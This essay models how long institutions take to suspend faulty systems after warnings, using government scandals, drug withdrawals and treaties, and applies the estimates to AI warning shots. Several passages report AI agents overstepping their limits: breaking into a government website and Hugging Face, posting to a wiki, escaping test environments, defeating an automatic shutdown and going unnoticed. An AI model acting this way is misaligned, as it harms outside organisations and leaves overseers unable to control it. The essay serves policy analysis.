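OpenAI has also been slow to tell the public about some incidents. On 16 September 2026 it disclosed six more, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It now aims to report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but these targets are voluntary. TechSpot reported that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the authorities heard about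 it only in September. Earlier in September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had just published evidence of about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

OpenAI features heavily here partly because it has published detailed timelines. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but measuring their lags would require knowing when staff first noticed a problem.

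### Were the pauses a sign of responsiveness?

No court or regulator ordered OpenAI to stop, but it still suspended far more than the faulty runs. In September, it called a halt across its most capable models after a single model contacted a chatbot, with no reported damage. The Australian employment department took 297 days to pause cancellations that were taking away people's income. Some of OpenAI's changes also lasted longer than the pauses. It abandoned the affected September run and planned to start again from the beginning, and its most advanced training now has no internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A short pause may simply mean that engineers fixed the fault quickly.

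The sceptical reading is that OpenAI made only stops that barely disrupted its work and were easy to reverse. It continued most other research in July, moved its computing to other models in August and resumed training after eleven days in September. The July measures came after the agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network. Any company would try to stop an intruder in its own systems, so those measures are weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if only outsiders were at risk. Two months after the first escape, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", another model got onto the internet and the automatic shutdown failed.

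The sceptics are right that the pauses did little to test willingness to give something up, but a pause can be a real response without giving up much. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI had evidence of the problem for eight weeks before the July alert and kept training. The Character.AI and Grok cases are closer to the government scandals than OpenAI's laboratory incidents are, because the harm fell mainly on people outside the company while the product stayed in use. The delays in those cases were thirteen and eight months respectively.

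## Estimating a stop rate from the lags

The four scandals give a stop rate of about 0.17 a year, counted from the first credible warning. At that rate, a faulty system has a 16% chance of suspension within a year of the warning and an even chance within about four years. Counting from an authoritative finding instead raises the chance within a year to 96%. Neither estimate is a good guide to faulty systems in general, because those that governments stop quickly rarely become scandals.

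### The dates side by side

For each system, the table gives the first credible warning (the early starting point), a prominent warning from outside the agency (the late starting point), and the authoritative finding. Each lag is in years and runs to the suspension date in the second column.

| System | Suspension | First credible warning | Later outside warning | Authoritative finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
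| MiDAS | 7 August 2015 | Judge Wheaton's ruling, April 2014: 1.3 | Federal lawsuit, April 2015: 0.3 | Labor Department, November 2015: already stopped |
| Robodebt | 19 November 2019 | Policy advice, November 2014: 5.0 | Tribunal decision, March 2017: 2.7 | Solicitor-General's opinion, September 2019: 0.15 |
| Horizon prosecutions | October 2013 | Lancashire expert, around 2003: about 10 | Computer Weekly article, May 2009: 4.4 | Clarke's advice, July 2013: 0.25 |
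| Dutch full repayment | 23 October 2019 | Veld's memo, October 2012: 7.1 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017: 2.2 | Council of State ruling, April 2019: 0.5 |
| Total | | 23.4 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

Simon Clarke's advice on Horizon is the weakest entry because it concerned an expert witness rather than the software. A stricter reader would not count a warning as credible until the High Court judgment of 2019, which would leave Horizon with no lag. But the Post Office could hardly dispute its own lawyer's view that its main witness had withheld what he knew.

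The MiDAS lag has a firm start date, but its end date is disputed. Government Technology quoted Jennifer Lord, who represents the accused workers in the state class action, as saying that "the drumbeat was loud in April of 2014". The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says it stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015. However, in May 2016 Michigan Public quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center as saying that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

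A cautious alternative suspension date for MiDAS is 11 January 2017, when a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection on the old findings until staff had reviewed them (Associated Press, 2017). Using that date would increase the MiDAS lag from 1.3 years to 2.7, but would lower the stop rate for all four systems only from 0.17 to 0.16.

### The constant-rate model

The simplest way to turn lags into a rate is to assume that a system's chance of suspension stays the same however long it has run since the warning. The stop rate is then the number of suspensions divided by the years at risk, which is the total time all the systems ran after their warnings. Four suspensions in 23.4 years give a rate of 4 ÷ 23.4 = 0.171 a year.

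The chance of suspension within t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t), where e is a constant of about 2.718. For one year, that is 1 − e^(−0.171), or 16%. This is slightly lower than the rate because some systems stop during the year, leaving fewer still running that could stop. Of 100 systems with this stop rate, 84 would still be running after one year, 71 after two and 18 after ten. The median, the time by which half have stopped, is 0.693 divided by the rate.

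| Clock starts at | Suspensions | Years at risk | Stop rate per year | Median | Chance within a year | 95% range for that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 4 | 23.4 | 0.17 | 4.1 years | 16% | 5% to 31% |
| Later outside warning | 4 | 9.6 | 0.42 | 1.7 years | 34% | 11% to 60% |
| Authoritative finding | 3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2½ months | 96% | 50% to almost 100% |

The ranges are wide because there are so few cases. The four lags add up to 23.4 years. There would be only a 2.5% chance of a total that long or longer if the true rate were 0.37 a year, and the same chance of a total that short or shorter if it were 0.047. The 95% range covers the rates in between. It accounts for chance variation, but not for mistakes in the dates or for the way the four cases became famous.

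Another analyst might reasonably start Robodebt with the lawyers' advice of December 2014, start the Dutch case with the officials' warning of August 2013, use the popular figure of fifteen years for Horizon and round MiDAS down. The lags would then be about 4.9, 6.2, 15 and 1.2 years. The rate would be 4 ÷ 27.3 = 0.147 a year, with a median of 4.7 years and a one-year chance of 14%, close to the 16% above even though Horizon's lag is 50% longer here.

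The constant-rate model does not fit the four cases very well. Three of the lags are longer than the model's median of 4.1 years, and the midpoint of the actual lags is about six years. With four cases this could easily be luck, but a sample that was missing short lags would probably show the same pattern.

### How to count systems that are still running

A system still running three years after a credible warning is a censored case. It adds three years to the denominator of the stop rate and nothing to the numerator, so the estimate reflects that nobody stopped the system in those years, without guessing when someone will.

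All four scandals have a suspension date, but only two have a retirement date. MiDAS went out of service 12.5 years after Judge Wheaton's ruling, and the whole Robodebt scheme closed 5.6 years after the first advice. Horizon is still running about 23 years after the Lancashire evidence, and this one unfinished case can make a large difference to an estimated retirement rate. The Dutch repayment rule was not software, so it has no retirement date.

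Two retirements in about 41 years at risk give a rate of 0.049 a year and a median time to retirement of 14 years. Excluding Horizon, the slowest system, because it has not yet been retired would leave two retirements in about 18 years. The rate would then be 0.11 a year and the median six years, making retirement look more than twice as fast.

The same mistake may affect the main estimate, because nobody knows how many other faulty systems are still running after a credible warning. Another 23 years at risk would halve the stop rate of 0.17, and six unknown systems that had each run for about four years since a warning would be enough to add them.

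### Why the starting point matters more than the arithmetic

The stop rate is almost twenty times as high when measured from the authoritative finding as when measured from the first warning. By comparison, the 95% range for the first-warning rate spans a factor of eight, and the ranges for the two starting points do not overlap. Changing individual dates, as in the examples above, moves the chance of a stop within a year by only a couple of percentage points.

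Nearly all of the delay came before the legal finding in each case. For Robodebt, 4.9 of the 5.0 years passed before the Australian government got an opinion from its Solicitor-General. In the Dutch case, 6.6 of the 7.1 years passed before the highest court first ruled against full repayment, and for Horizon, almost all of the ten years passed before Clarke wrote his advice.

A constant rate therefore describes each of these systems poorly. The chance of suspension was very low for years and then suddenly very high. The periods before an authoritative finding total about 22.5 years and include only one suspension, that of MiDAS, which gives a rate of 0.044 a year, or a chance of about 4% within a year. The estimate is fragile because it depends on a single suspension, but it suggests that even 16% may be too high when officials have only a memo or a critical report.

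The 96% figure depends on hindsight, because people tend to call an opinion authoritative if the system stopped soon afterwards, which shortens the measured lag. For Robodebt, the Australian Government Solicitor's draft advice of March 2019 could also count as authoritative, and it came nearly eight months before the suspension. Using that earlier date lowers the stop rate from 3.3 to 2.1 a year and the chance of a stop within a year from 96% to 88%. That is still high, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which opinion would prove decisive.

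### How selection on delay distorts the rate

Selection on delay, which means choosing cases partly because they took a long time, can make institutions look much slower than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 faulty systems. Half belong to alert agencies and have a stop rate of 2 a year, and half belong to stubborn agencies and have a stop rate of 0.15 a year. A system becomes a scandal only if it is still running a year after the warning.

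| | Fast systems | Slow systems | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at the time of the warning | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Stopped within a year | 432 | 70 | 502 |
| Still running after a year, so a scandal | 68 | 430 | 498 |

Agencies stopped half of all systems within a year, but about 86% of the scandals involve slow systems. A researcher who studied only the scandals would find an average lag of 6.8 years. From that lag, the constant-rate formula would give a stop rate of 0.15 per year and a 14% chance of a stop within one year, although the true chance is 50%.

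The estimate from scandals also changes surprisingly little when the mix of systems changes.

| Share of systems that are fast | True chance of stopping within a year | Stop rate estimated from scandals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.13 |
| Half | 50% | 0.15 |
| Nine in ten | 79% | 0.25 |

All three estimates fall well within the range of 0.05 to 0.37 that the four real scandals allow. The scandals are therefore consistent both with governments stopping most faulty systems within a year and with their hardly ever doing so.

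Statisticians can partly correct for this by leaving out the time a system had to survive to enter the sample. If every scandal had to last a year, each case contributes only its years after the first. The four real cases then have 19.4 years at risk and a stop rate of 0.21 per year. This is a better estimate for systems that have already run for a year after a warning, but it doesn't cover the first year, when the alert agencies act.

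The one-year threshold is a simplification, since harm that reaches many people at once can become a scandal much faster. England's exam grades caused a national outcry within days. But a system that harms people one at a time, as all four did through individual accusations or debts, usually has to run for a while before anyone sees a pattern.

Adding more recent cases roughly shows how much the missing short lags matter. England's exam grades, Oregon's child welfare tool and Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations add three suspensions but only about 1.1 years at risk. This raises the stop rate from 0.17 to 0.29 and the chance of suspension within a year from 16% to 25%. Including the Australian Penalty Zone error, which lasted more than three years, leaves both figures almost unchanged. These are still cases that happened to be well documented, so the 25% estimate is also biased.

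The survey by Redden and colleagues cannot fill the gap, because it contains no years at risk from systems that kept running.

### Warnings that proved false

All four scandals began with correct warnings. An official who receives a warning doesn't yet know whether it is correct, and some warnings that look credible are wrong. When an agency rightly keeps its system running after a wrong warning, there is no scandal and nobody records a lag.

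Suppose 100 systems receive credible warnings and only 20 are faulty. If agencies stop 16% of the faulty ones within a year and none of the others, they will stop about three of the 100. The stop rate from the scandals would therefore be much too high a forecast for a system that has just received a warning. It would also be unfair to blame the agencies for all 97 that kept running, since 80 of them worked properly.

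Medicine has records that start from warnings instead of withdrawals. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* reports that about 5% to 7% of drugs with safety alerts were withdrawn, often after several earlier alerts. A third of the Spanish alerts led to restrictions on how doctors could use the medicine, and the authorities changed the product information for almost half of the medicines, so an alert that did not lead to withdrawal was not necessarily false.

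Agencies also have options between doing nothing and stopping, such as having staff check each decision. A stop rate treats a useful restriction the same as doing nothing. But counting every restriction as a stop would include failed repairs, such as Robodebt's pause in January 2017.

### Inquiries that find earlier warnings

Investigators tend to find earlier warnings when they search more thoroughly. Australia has examined Robodebt twice, first through the royal commission and then through the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. Michigan has held no comparable inquiry, so its lag could be fifteen months rather than Robodebt's five years partly because people searched less thoroughly.

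The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) shows that a thorough search can find many warnings. Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services, had worried about the scheme's legality since early 2017 and asked to consult outside lawyers, but did not get permission. In April 2018, 19 months before the suspension, Terry Carney, a law professor who had criticised the scheme in a tribunal decision, published an article subtitled "Debts Without Legal Proofs or Moral Authority".

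Entering each of these warnings as a separate case would be wrong. Their lags overlap and end with the same suspension, so ten warnings about Robodebt are not independent tests of how governments respond. Counting them separately would also give the most weight to the best-investigated scandal. Using one starting point per system avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for the possibility that repeated warnings eventually have more effect than a single one.

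A pessimistic estimate could use the earliest defensible warning date for every system. Horizon would start with the subpostmasters' complaints of June 1999 and the Dutch case with the State Advocate's advice of 2009. MiDAS would start at its launch, assuming Stephen Geskey had already objected to its fraud rules. The years at risk would rise from 23.4 to about 31, and the chance of suspension within a year would fall from 16% to 12%. Future discoveries are therefore unlikely to change the estimate much, unless they show that officials received an authoritative finding and hid it.

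Having only four cases is a bigger problem. Without Horizon, the estimated chance of suspension within a year would be 20%, and without MiDAS it would be 13%. Keeping all four and adding a fifth with a twenty-year lag would lower the estimate to 11%.

### The lag for withdrawn medicines

Medicine offers a much larger set of cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for prescription medicines that companies or authorities had withdrawn because of side effects. For each one, they recorded the dates of the launch, the first published report of the side effect and the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the medians in years, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

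| Interval | All 462 medicines | The 286 launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

For medicines, the closest equivalent of the lag is the interval from first report to first withdrawal. The constant-rate model gives a median lag of about four years for the four scandals, which is between the medians of three and six years for medicines. This agreement is partly accidental, because the medical lag starts and ends differently.

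The medical lag starts at a weaker warning. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. A first report of that kind may not meet the standard for a credible warning, so counting from it makes the lag look longer. The lag also ends at the first withdrawal in any country, which makes it look shorter, since only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

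The painkiller metamizole shows that a single end date can be misleading. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it a second time in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale throughout. The constant-rate model does not account for products that return to the market.

The medical lags are also too spread out to fit a constant rate. With a constant rate and a median of six years, a quarter of the withdrawals would come within 2.5 years and three quarters within 12. In fact, a quarter came within one year and three quarters within 15. A mixture of fast and slow cases would produce this wider spread.

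Data from an earlier study show a similar pattern. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 medicines withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, and another 12 in the second year. The chance of withdrawal was therefore 38% in the first year and 24% in the second for those that remained. A falling chance can mean that institutions lose interest in old warnings, or just that the easy cases are resolved first and the hard ones remain.

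Deaths from overdoses took 13 years on average to lead to a withdrawal, compared with four for deaths at normal doses. Regulators may have found it easier to blame the patient than the medicine for an overdose. The Post Office spent years blaming subpostmasters for Horizon's errors, so a similar effect may help explain its long lag, but two examples from such different fields are weak evidence.

Both medical studies have their own selection problem, since they include only medicines that were eventually withdrawn. They leave out any dangerous drug that is still on sale everywhere, however old the first report. Onakpoya and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 2% of the drugs approved in the United States between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. Most of the others were presumably safe enough to keep, but nobody can calculate a stop rate for dangerous drugs without knowing how many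 dangerous ones stayed on sale.

The shorter lag for newer medicines may come partly from the same problem. The 2016 study could include a drug launched in 1995 only if it was withdrawn by 2014, so the slowest withdrawals among recent drugs are missing. Even with this bias towards short lags, the interval from first report to withdrawal did not become consistently shorter for drugs launched after 1960, although doctors became quicker to report side effects.

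### Case histories chosen for their delay

Historians of environmental hazards have instead used case studies to examine whether authorities could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies. According to IISD (2013), a second volume in 2013 added 20 more case studies, on subjects including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning.

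The agency chose these cases because action was delayed. Holdrege, in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, quotes its description of them as "instances where early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken". A stop rate calculated from them would be meaningless, because the selection excluded hazards that authorities dealt with promptly.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) was meant to show the consequences of neglecting the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act on a serious threat before the science is certain. A detailed history of a failure suits that purpose better than an average or a table of 462 withdrawal dates, because it can show who had the evidence, why they doubted it and what they stood to lose by acting.

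Onakpoya and colleagues chose medicines that were withdrawn, however long that took, so their sample includes cases where institutions acted quickly. At least a quarter of the medicines had left the market in at least one country within about a year of the first report.

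## Whether the base rate applies to warning shots from advanced AI

The four scandals suggest a 16% chance that an institution stops a faulty system within a year of a credible warning. That figure is probably too low for a single dangerous AI system, because a developer or a government can switch one off within hours of deciding to. It is probably too high for a slowdown across the whole field, because rival companies and countries would have to slow down together.

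### Where the idea came from

Early writing on AI risk, especially by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, often assumed there would be no useful warning, because an AI with harmful goals would behave well until it was strong enough to take control. Partial failures now look more likely than they did then. Companies replace their models often, and a model can be very good at one task and poor at another, so it might attempt something dangerous and fail in public.

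Charbel-Raphaël (2024), in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?*, doubted that such a failure would persuade governments to act, because AI development may become irreversible at some point and people could pass that point without noticing. The writer Gwern, quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objected that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A worried person sees a near miss where someone else sees a minor bug that engineers have already fixed. In the Horizon scandal, an unexplained shortfall likewise looked like theft to Post Office investigators and like a software fault to the subpostmaster.

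By July 2026 the mainstream press was using the term "warning shot". Fortune and *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) both applied it to the attack by OpenAI's test agents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that there had already been several similar signals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. Over the following winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep inside a 244-page document, that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.

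Politicians did little about any of these. On 3 August 2026, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. That was almost nine months after the first report, and the letters did not stop anything. According to the essay, the July incident may have got attention partly because the company told people it mattered. That is plausible, but the incident was also more serious, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown security flaw.

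### Eight conditions for an effective warning

Eight conditions help predict whether a warning shot will lead to strong action. The event has to be likely to happen, and early enough for action to help. It should be sudden, unexpected, and visceral, so that people feel it rather than merely read about it. People must attribute it to AI, and it must cause a backlash against further AI development. Someone also needs to have a workable response available.

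An event can be terrible and still fail some of these tests. Suppose someone used AI to design a virus that caused a pandemic. The pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments would want more AI to help develop vaccines.

Five of the conditions can be applied to the scandals. The other three do not help much, because the warnings happened, they came early enough to prevent harm, and it is hard to know what each official expected. The table scores each scandal at the time of its first credible warning, except England's exam grades, which it scores on the day students received them.

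| System | Visceral | Sudden | Attributed to the system | Backlash against it | Response available | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | no | partly | yes | no | yes | 1.3 years |
| Robodebt | no | no | yes | no | yes | 5 years |
| Dutch full repayment | partly | no | yes | no | partly | 7 years |
| Horizon | no | no | partly | no | yes | about 10 years |
| England's exam grades | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 days |

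The conditions would have predicted a slow response in all four scandals, but they are much worse at explaining why Michigan took fifteen months and the Post Office took ten years. MiDAS scores slightly better than Horizon, but someone who already knows the lags could easily adjust an entry or two to get that result.

Early warnings also meet few of the conditions, almost by definition, because a warning tends to meet them only once people are being hurt. When a parliamentary committee questioned England's grading method in July 2020, nobody had yet received a grade, so the warning was neither visceral nor sudden, and the government kept the method. With advanced AI, the hope is to act before people are being hurt.

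The conditions also leave out what the institution would lose by stopping. Australian officials had a precise warning and an easy alternative in 2014, but they also had a proposal that was expected to save $1.2 billion.

### Chernobyl, the ozone layer and international agreements

A warning shot from advanced AI may require an agreement between countries, which none of the four scandals did. The fastest precedent for such an agreement followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Within five months, countries had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other deal with them.

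Five conditions seem to have made this possible:

- an institution with technical expertise that both sides in the Cold War accepted, the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- a clear cause, because the radiation obviously came from a Soviet reactor;
- harm that crossed borders;
- governments whose interests were close enough for them to agree;
- a solution that officials could draft quickly.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania did not harm other countries and led to no treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. After COVID-19, countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join and which nobody can directly enforce.

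The treaty on the ozone layer took much longer than the Chernobyl conventions. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chemicals used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Industry successfully resisted regulation for about a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after the first scientific warning but only two after the report of the hole. By 1985 the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

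The Montreal Protocol is a better comparison for AI than the Chernobyl conventions, even though it took longer, because it required countries to phase out a profitable product, as a halt to AI development would. The Chernobyl conventions covered information sharing and assistance, and did not require any country to shut down a reactor. But AI has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs and no established international body with comparable expertise and authority, and the leading countries regard each other as rivals. On this evidence, a treaty restricting AI development would probably take years after a warning. This estimate rests on a handful of famous cases, though, and it is easy to find conditions that fit so few cases in hindsight.

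### The argument that a disaster would not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even a frightening warning shot would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In Tan's model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy such a system first. The first to deploy gets the whole benefit if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe, whoever deployed it.

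Suppose the system costs 10 to deploy, has an 80% chance of being safe, and would be worth 20 if safe, and that each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −14. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100, or −20, so deploying first is the smaller loss. The table shows what happens if a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be twice as bad. Tan's comparison does not include the last row.

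| Outcome for one side | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −14 | −34 |
| Its rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better by 6 in both columns. The first two rows both include the harm from the catastrophe, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

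The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. Both sides would be better off if neither deployed. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, waiting is better for anyone who puts the chance of the rival deploying below 70%. If the loss is 200, waiting is better up to 85%. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to justify unless the rival is almost certain to go ahead. Tan acknowledges that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion, though about rivals who have not yet started racing, while Tan's model is about a race already under way.

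A warning shot could change people's estimates of safety as well as of the size of a catastrophe. If it cut the estimated chance of a safe system from 80% to 40%, deploying first would be worth −62 and letting the rival go first −60, so waiting would be slightly better even if the rival were certain to deploy. But if each side blames the danger mainly on the other's carelessness, a warning shot has the opposite effect and strengthens the incentive to go first. A developer that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 60% safe gains 26 by going first instead of letting the rival do so, and 46 if the catastrophe is twice as bad. Developers may well think this way, since several of their leaders have justified joining the race by saying that others would be less careful.

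The assumption that the winner takes everything is also questionable, because several companies now sell competing models. Sharing the benefits could remove the pressure to go first. In the example, if the second to deploy could expect 40% of the benefit, neither side would deploy until the system was worth 62.5, where the two together break even. Tan proposes treaties to share the gains, and deposits that a developer would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice what the catastrophe would cost each side. Tan admits that nobody could pay this, but smaller deposits would still help.

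The model is a good reason to expect less from a warning shot when rivals distrust each other, but its strongest claim, that a disaster's scale has no effect, follows from assumptions that may not hold. Tan also says a warning shot could work if it is severe enough to make governments introduce liability or sharing.

### How fast governments can move

Governments sometimes act far faster than they did in the four scandals. Most of the examples below come from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), which proposes rules for AI modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research.

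| Event | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First plane hits the World Trade Center, 2001 | Aviation authority closes US airspace | within an hour |
| Chernobyl explosion, 1986 | Authorities evacuate the nearest town | 36 hours |
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Governor announces a partial evacuation | about 56 hours |
| First SARS case in Singapore, 2003 | Government starts quarantining people | within a month |
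| Fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, 1975 | Regulator introduces new fire safety rules | about 5 years |

In the quickest cases, one authority had both the power and the means to act. American nuclear plants must also report emergencies to the regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, so officials do not have to wait to learn of them from a journalist or a lawsuit.

But the emergency times start at the accident or attack, when the harm was already obvious, so they do not measure how long officials took to respond to earlier warnings. Evacuating a town also did not stop anyone from operating other reactors. The Browns Ferry fire is closer to a warning shot, because it was serious but did not become a nuclear disaster. The new rules that followed the fire took about as long as the suspension of Robodebt.

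The US government has already shown that it can take an AI model offline quickly. In June 2026, after a warning from Amazon, it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, and a source told Fortune that the company had been given 90 minutes to comply. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order. The government relaxed the restrictions about two weeks later, Fortune reported. The 90 minutes covers only compliance with the order, not the time between Amazon's warning and the order. The case is still strong evidence that governments can stop a company's product without new laws or a long court case.

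### How AI differs from the four scandals

The benefit claimants, parents in debt and subpostmasters harmed by the scandals had little power, and officials suspected many of them of dishonesty. A dangerous AI system could threaten large companies, governments and the officials' own families, which should shorten the lag between warning and suspension. The speed of the American order after Amazon's warning fits that expectation. But the threat would shorten the lag only if powerful people believed they were at risk. Officials could ignore a warning shot that hurt only people without influence as easily as they ignored mistaken debt notices.

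In the scandals, the state ran the system, collected the money and defended both in court. Companies usually run AI systems, and a government can order them to stop without admitting a mistake of its own. A company's managers can also stop a system without changing the law. Both points favour a shorter lag once a fault is known. But governments knew, or could find out, what their own software was doing, whereas they often depend on an AI company to report a problem, so faults may take longer to discover.

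Visibility also works in both directions, since it should shorten the lag compared with the scandals for a public failure but could lengthen it for a problem inside a laboratory. An AI that breaks into another company leaves a victim and a trail of records, so the cause can be clearer than it was for a subpostmaster with a missing £5,000. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's days-long attack, Axios reported. A more capable system might hide what it was doing, and a near miss has no victims to complain.

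None of the four agencies faced serious competition. Michigan, for example, did not fall behind Ohio by checking fraud cases by hand. AI companies and countries worry about falling behind, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy now makes slowing down conditional on what its rivals verifiably do. Rivalry therefore lengthens the estimated lag between warning and suspension. The effect is small for suspending one faulty run, which delays a developer by days or weeks, and very large for halting all frontier development.

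The burden of stopping follows the same pattern. Ending automated fraud decisions in Michigan meant more work for staff, and ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings. Pausing a single AI model is often less of a burden than either, because customers and researchers can use another one. A general halt would be a much greater burden on the companies, and governments might lose military and economic advantages. Developers can also use a failure to promote their models. Lawfare argued that OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face attack "doubles as an advertisement", since it stressed how capable the models were. The same week that much of the coverage appeared, OpenAI's chief executive was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model.

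Reversibility matters more for AI than it did in any of the scandals. Governments could refund debts and quash convictions, though they could not give people back the lost years. Once a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so suspension may be impossible. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes five levels of severity for losing control of AI. People can still intervene and correct the problem at the third level, but may be unable to at the fourth. Irreversibility makes a slow response much more harmful, though it does not always make institutions slower. For published models, it can mean that the lag between warning and suspension never ends.

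Finally, AI improves quickly. If AI systems took over AI research, progress could speed up further, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that safeguards that take years to establish would then come too late. Faster progress need not lengthen the lag in months, and AI might even help governments investigate more quickly. But much more would change during a fifteen-month delay than changed with MiDAS, whose software stayed the same throughout. A warning might describe a model that the developer had since replaced, which would give the developer an easy reason to dismiss the warning.

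### What the lags imply for the time left

Whether an institution is too slow depends on how much time it has. The table gives the chance of a stop within six months, two years and ten years at several rates that the cases suggest. The AI rate uses the GPT-4o, Character.AI, Grok and Hugging Face cases, counted from the first warning in each. It leaves out the two cases in which the count starts from OpenAI's own formal alert or finding.

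| Cases used | Stop rate per year | Six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandals, while no authoritative finding exists | 0.044 | 2% | 8% | 36% |
| Scandals, from the first credible warning | 0.17 | 8% | 29% | 82% |
| Scandals, from a later outside warning | 0.42 | 19% | 57% | 98% |
| Four AI incidents | 2.1 | 65% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Scandals, from an authoritative finding | 3.3 | 81% | over 99% | almost 100% |

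Even institutions as slow as those in the scandals would usually act in time if they had ten years left, but with six months they usually would not, unless they already had a finding they could not dispute. Michigan's fifteen-month lag would meet a two-year deadline with nine months to spare but miss a six-month deadline by nine months. Robodebt's five-year lag would miss either deadline.

The AI row is encouraging but applies only to single products or training runs. It also includes only cases that ended in a restriction, so it omits any product that a developer kept running despite a good warning. For a slowdown of the whole field, the first two rows are a better starting point, and rivalry is a reason to estimate a lower rate than they show.

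Nobody knows how long governments will be able to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they could lose that ability, for example because powerful chips spread or a developer releases a catastrophically dangerous model. It may be impossible to tell when they have lost it, so Barnett recommends caution.

This uncertainty makes the chance of acting in time lower than the average time available would suggest. Suppose an institution is equally likely to have six months, two years or ten years to act. The average is a little over four years, which would give it a 51% chance of acting in time at the scandals' rate of 0.17 a year. But the average of the chances for the three periods is 40%, because each additional year raises the chance by less than the year before.

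To have a 90% chance of stopping within six months, an institution would need a median response time of about eight weeks. The Australian government took about that long after its Solicitor-General's opinion, but the institution's eight weeks would have to start at the first credible warning.

### The case for deciding in advance

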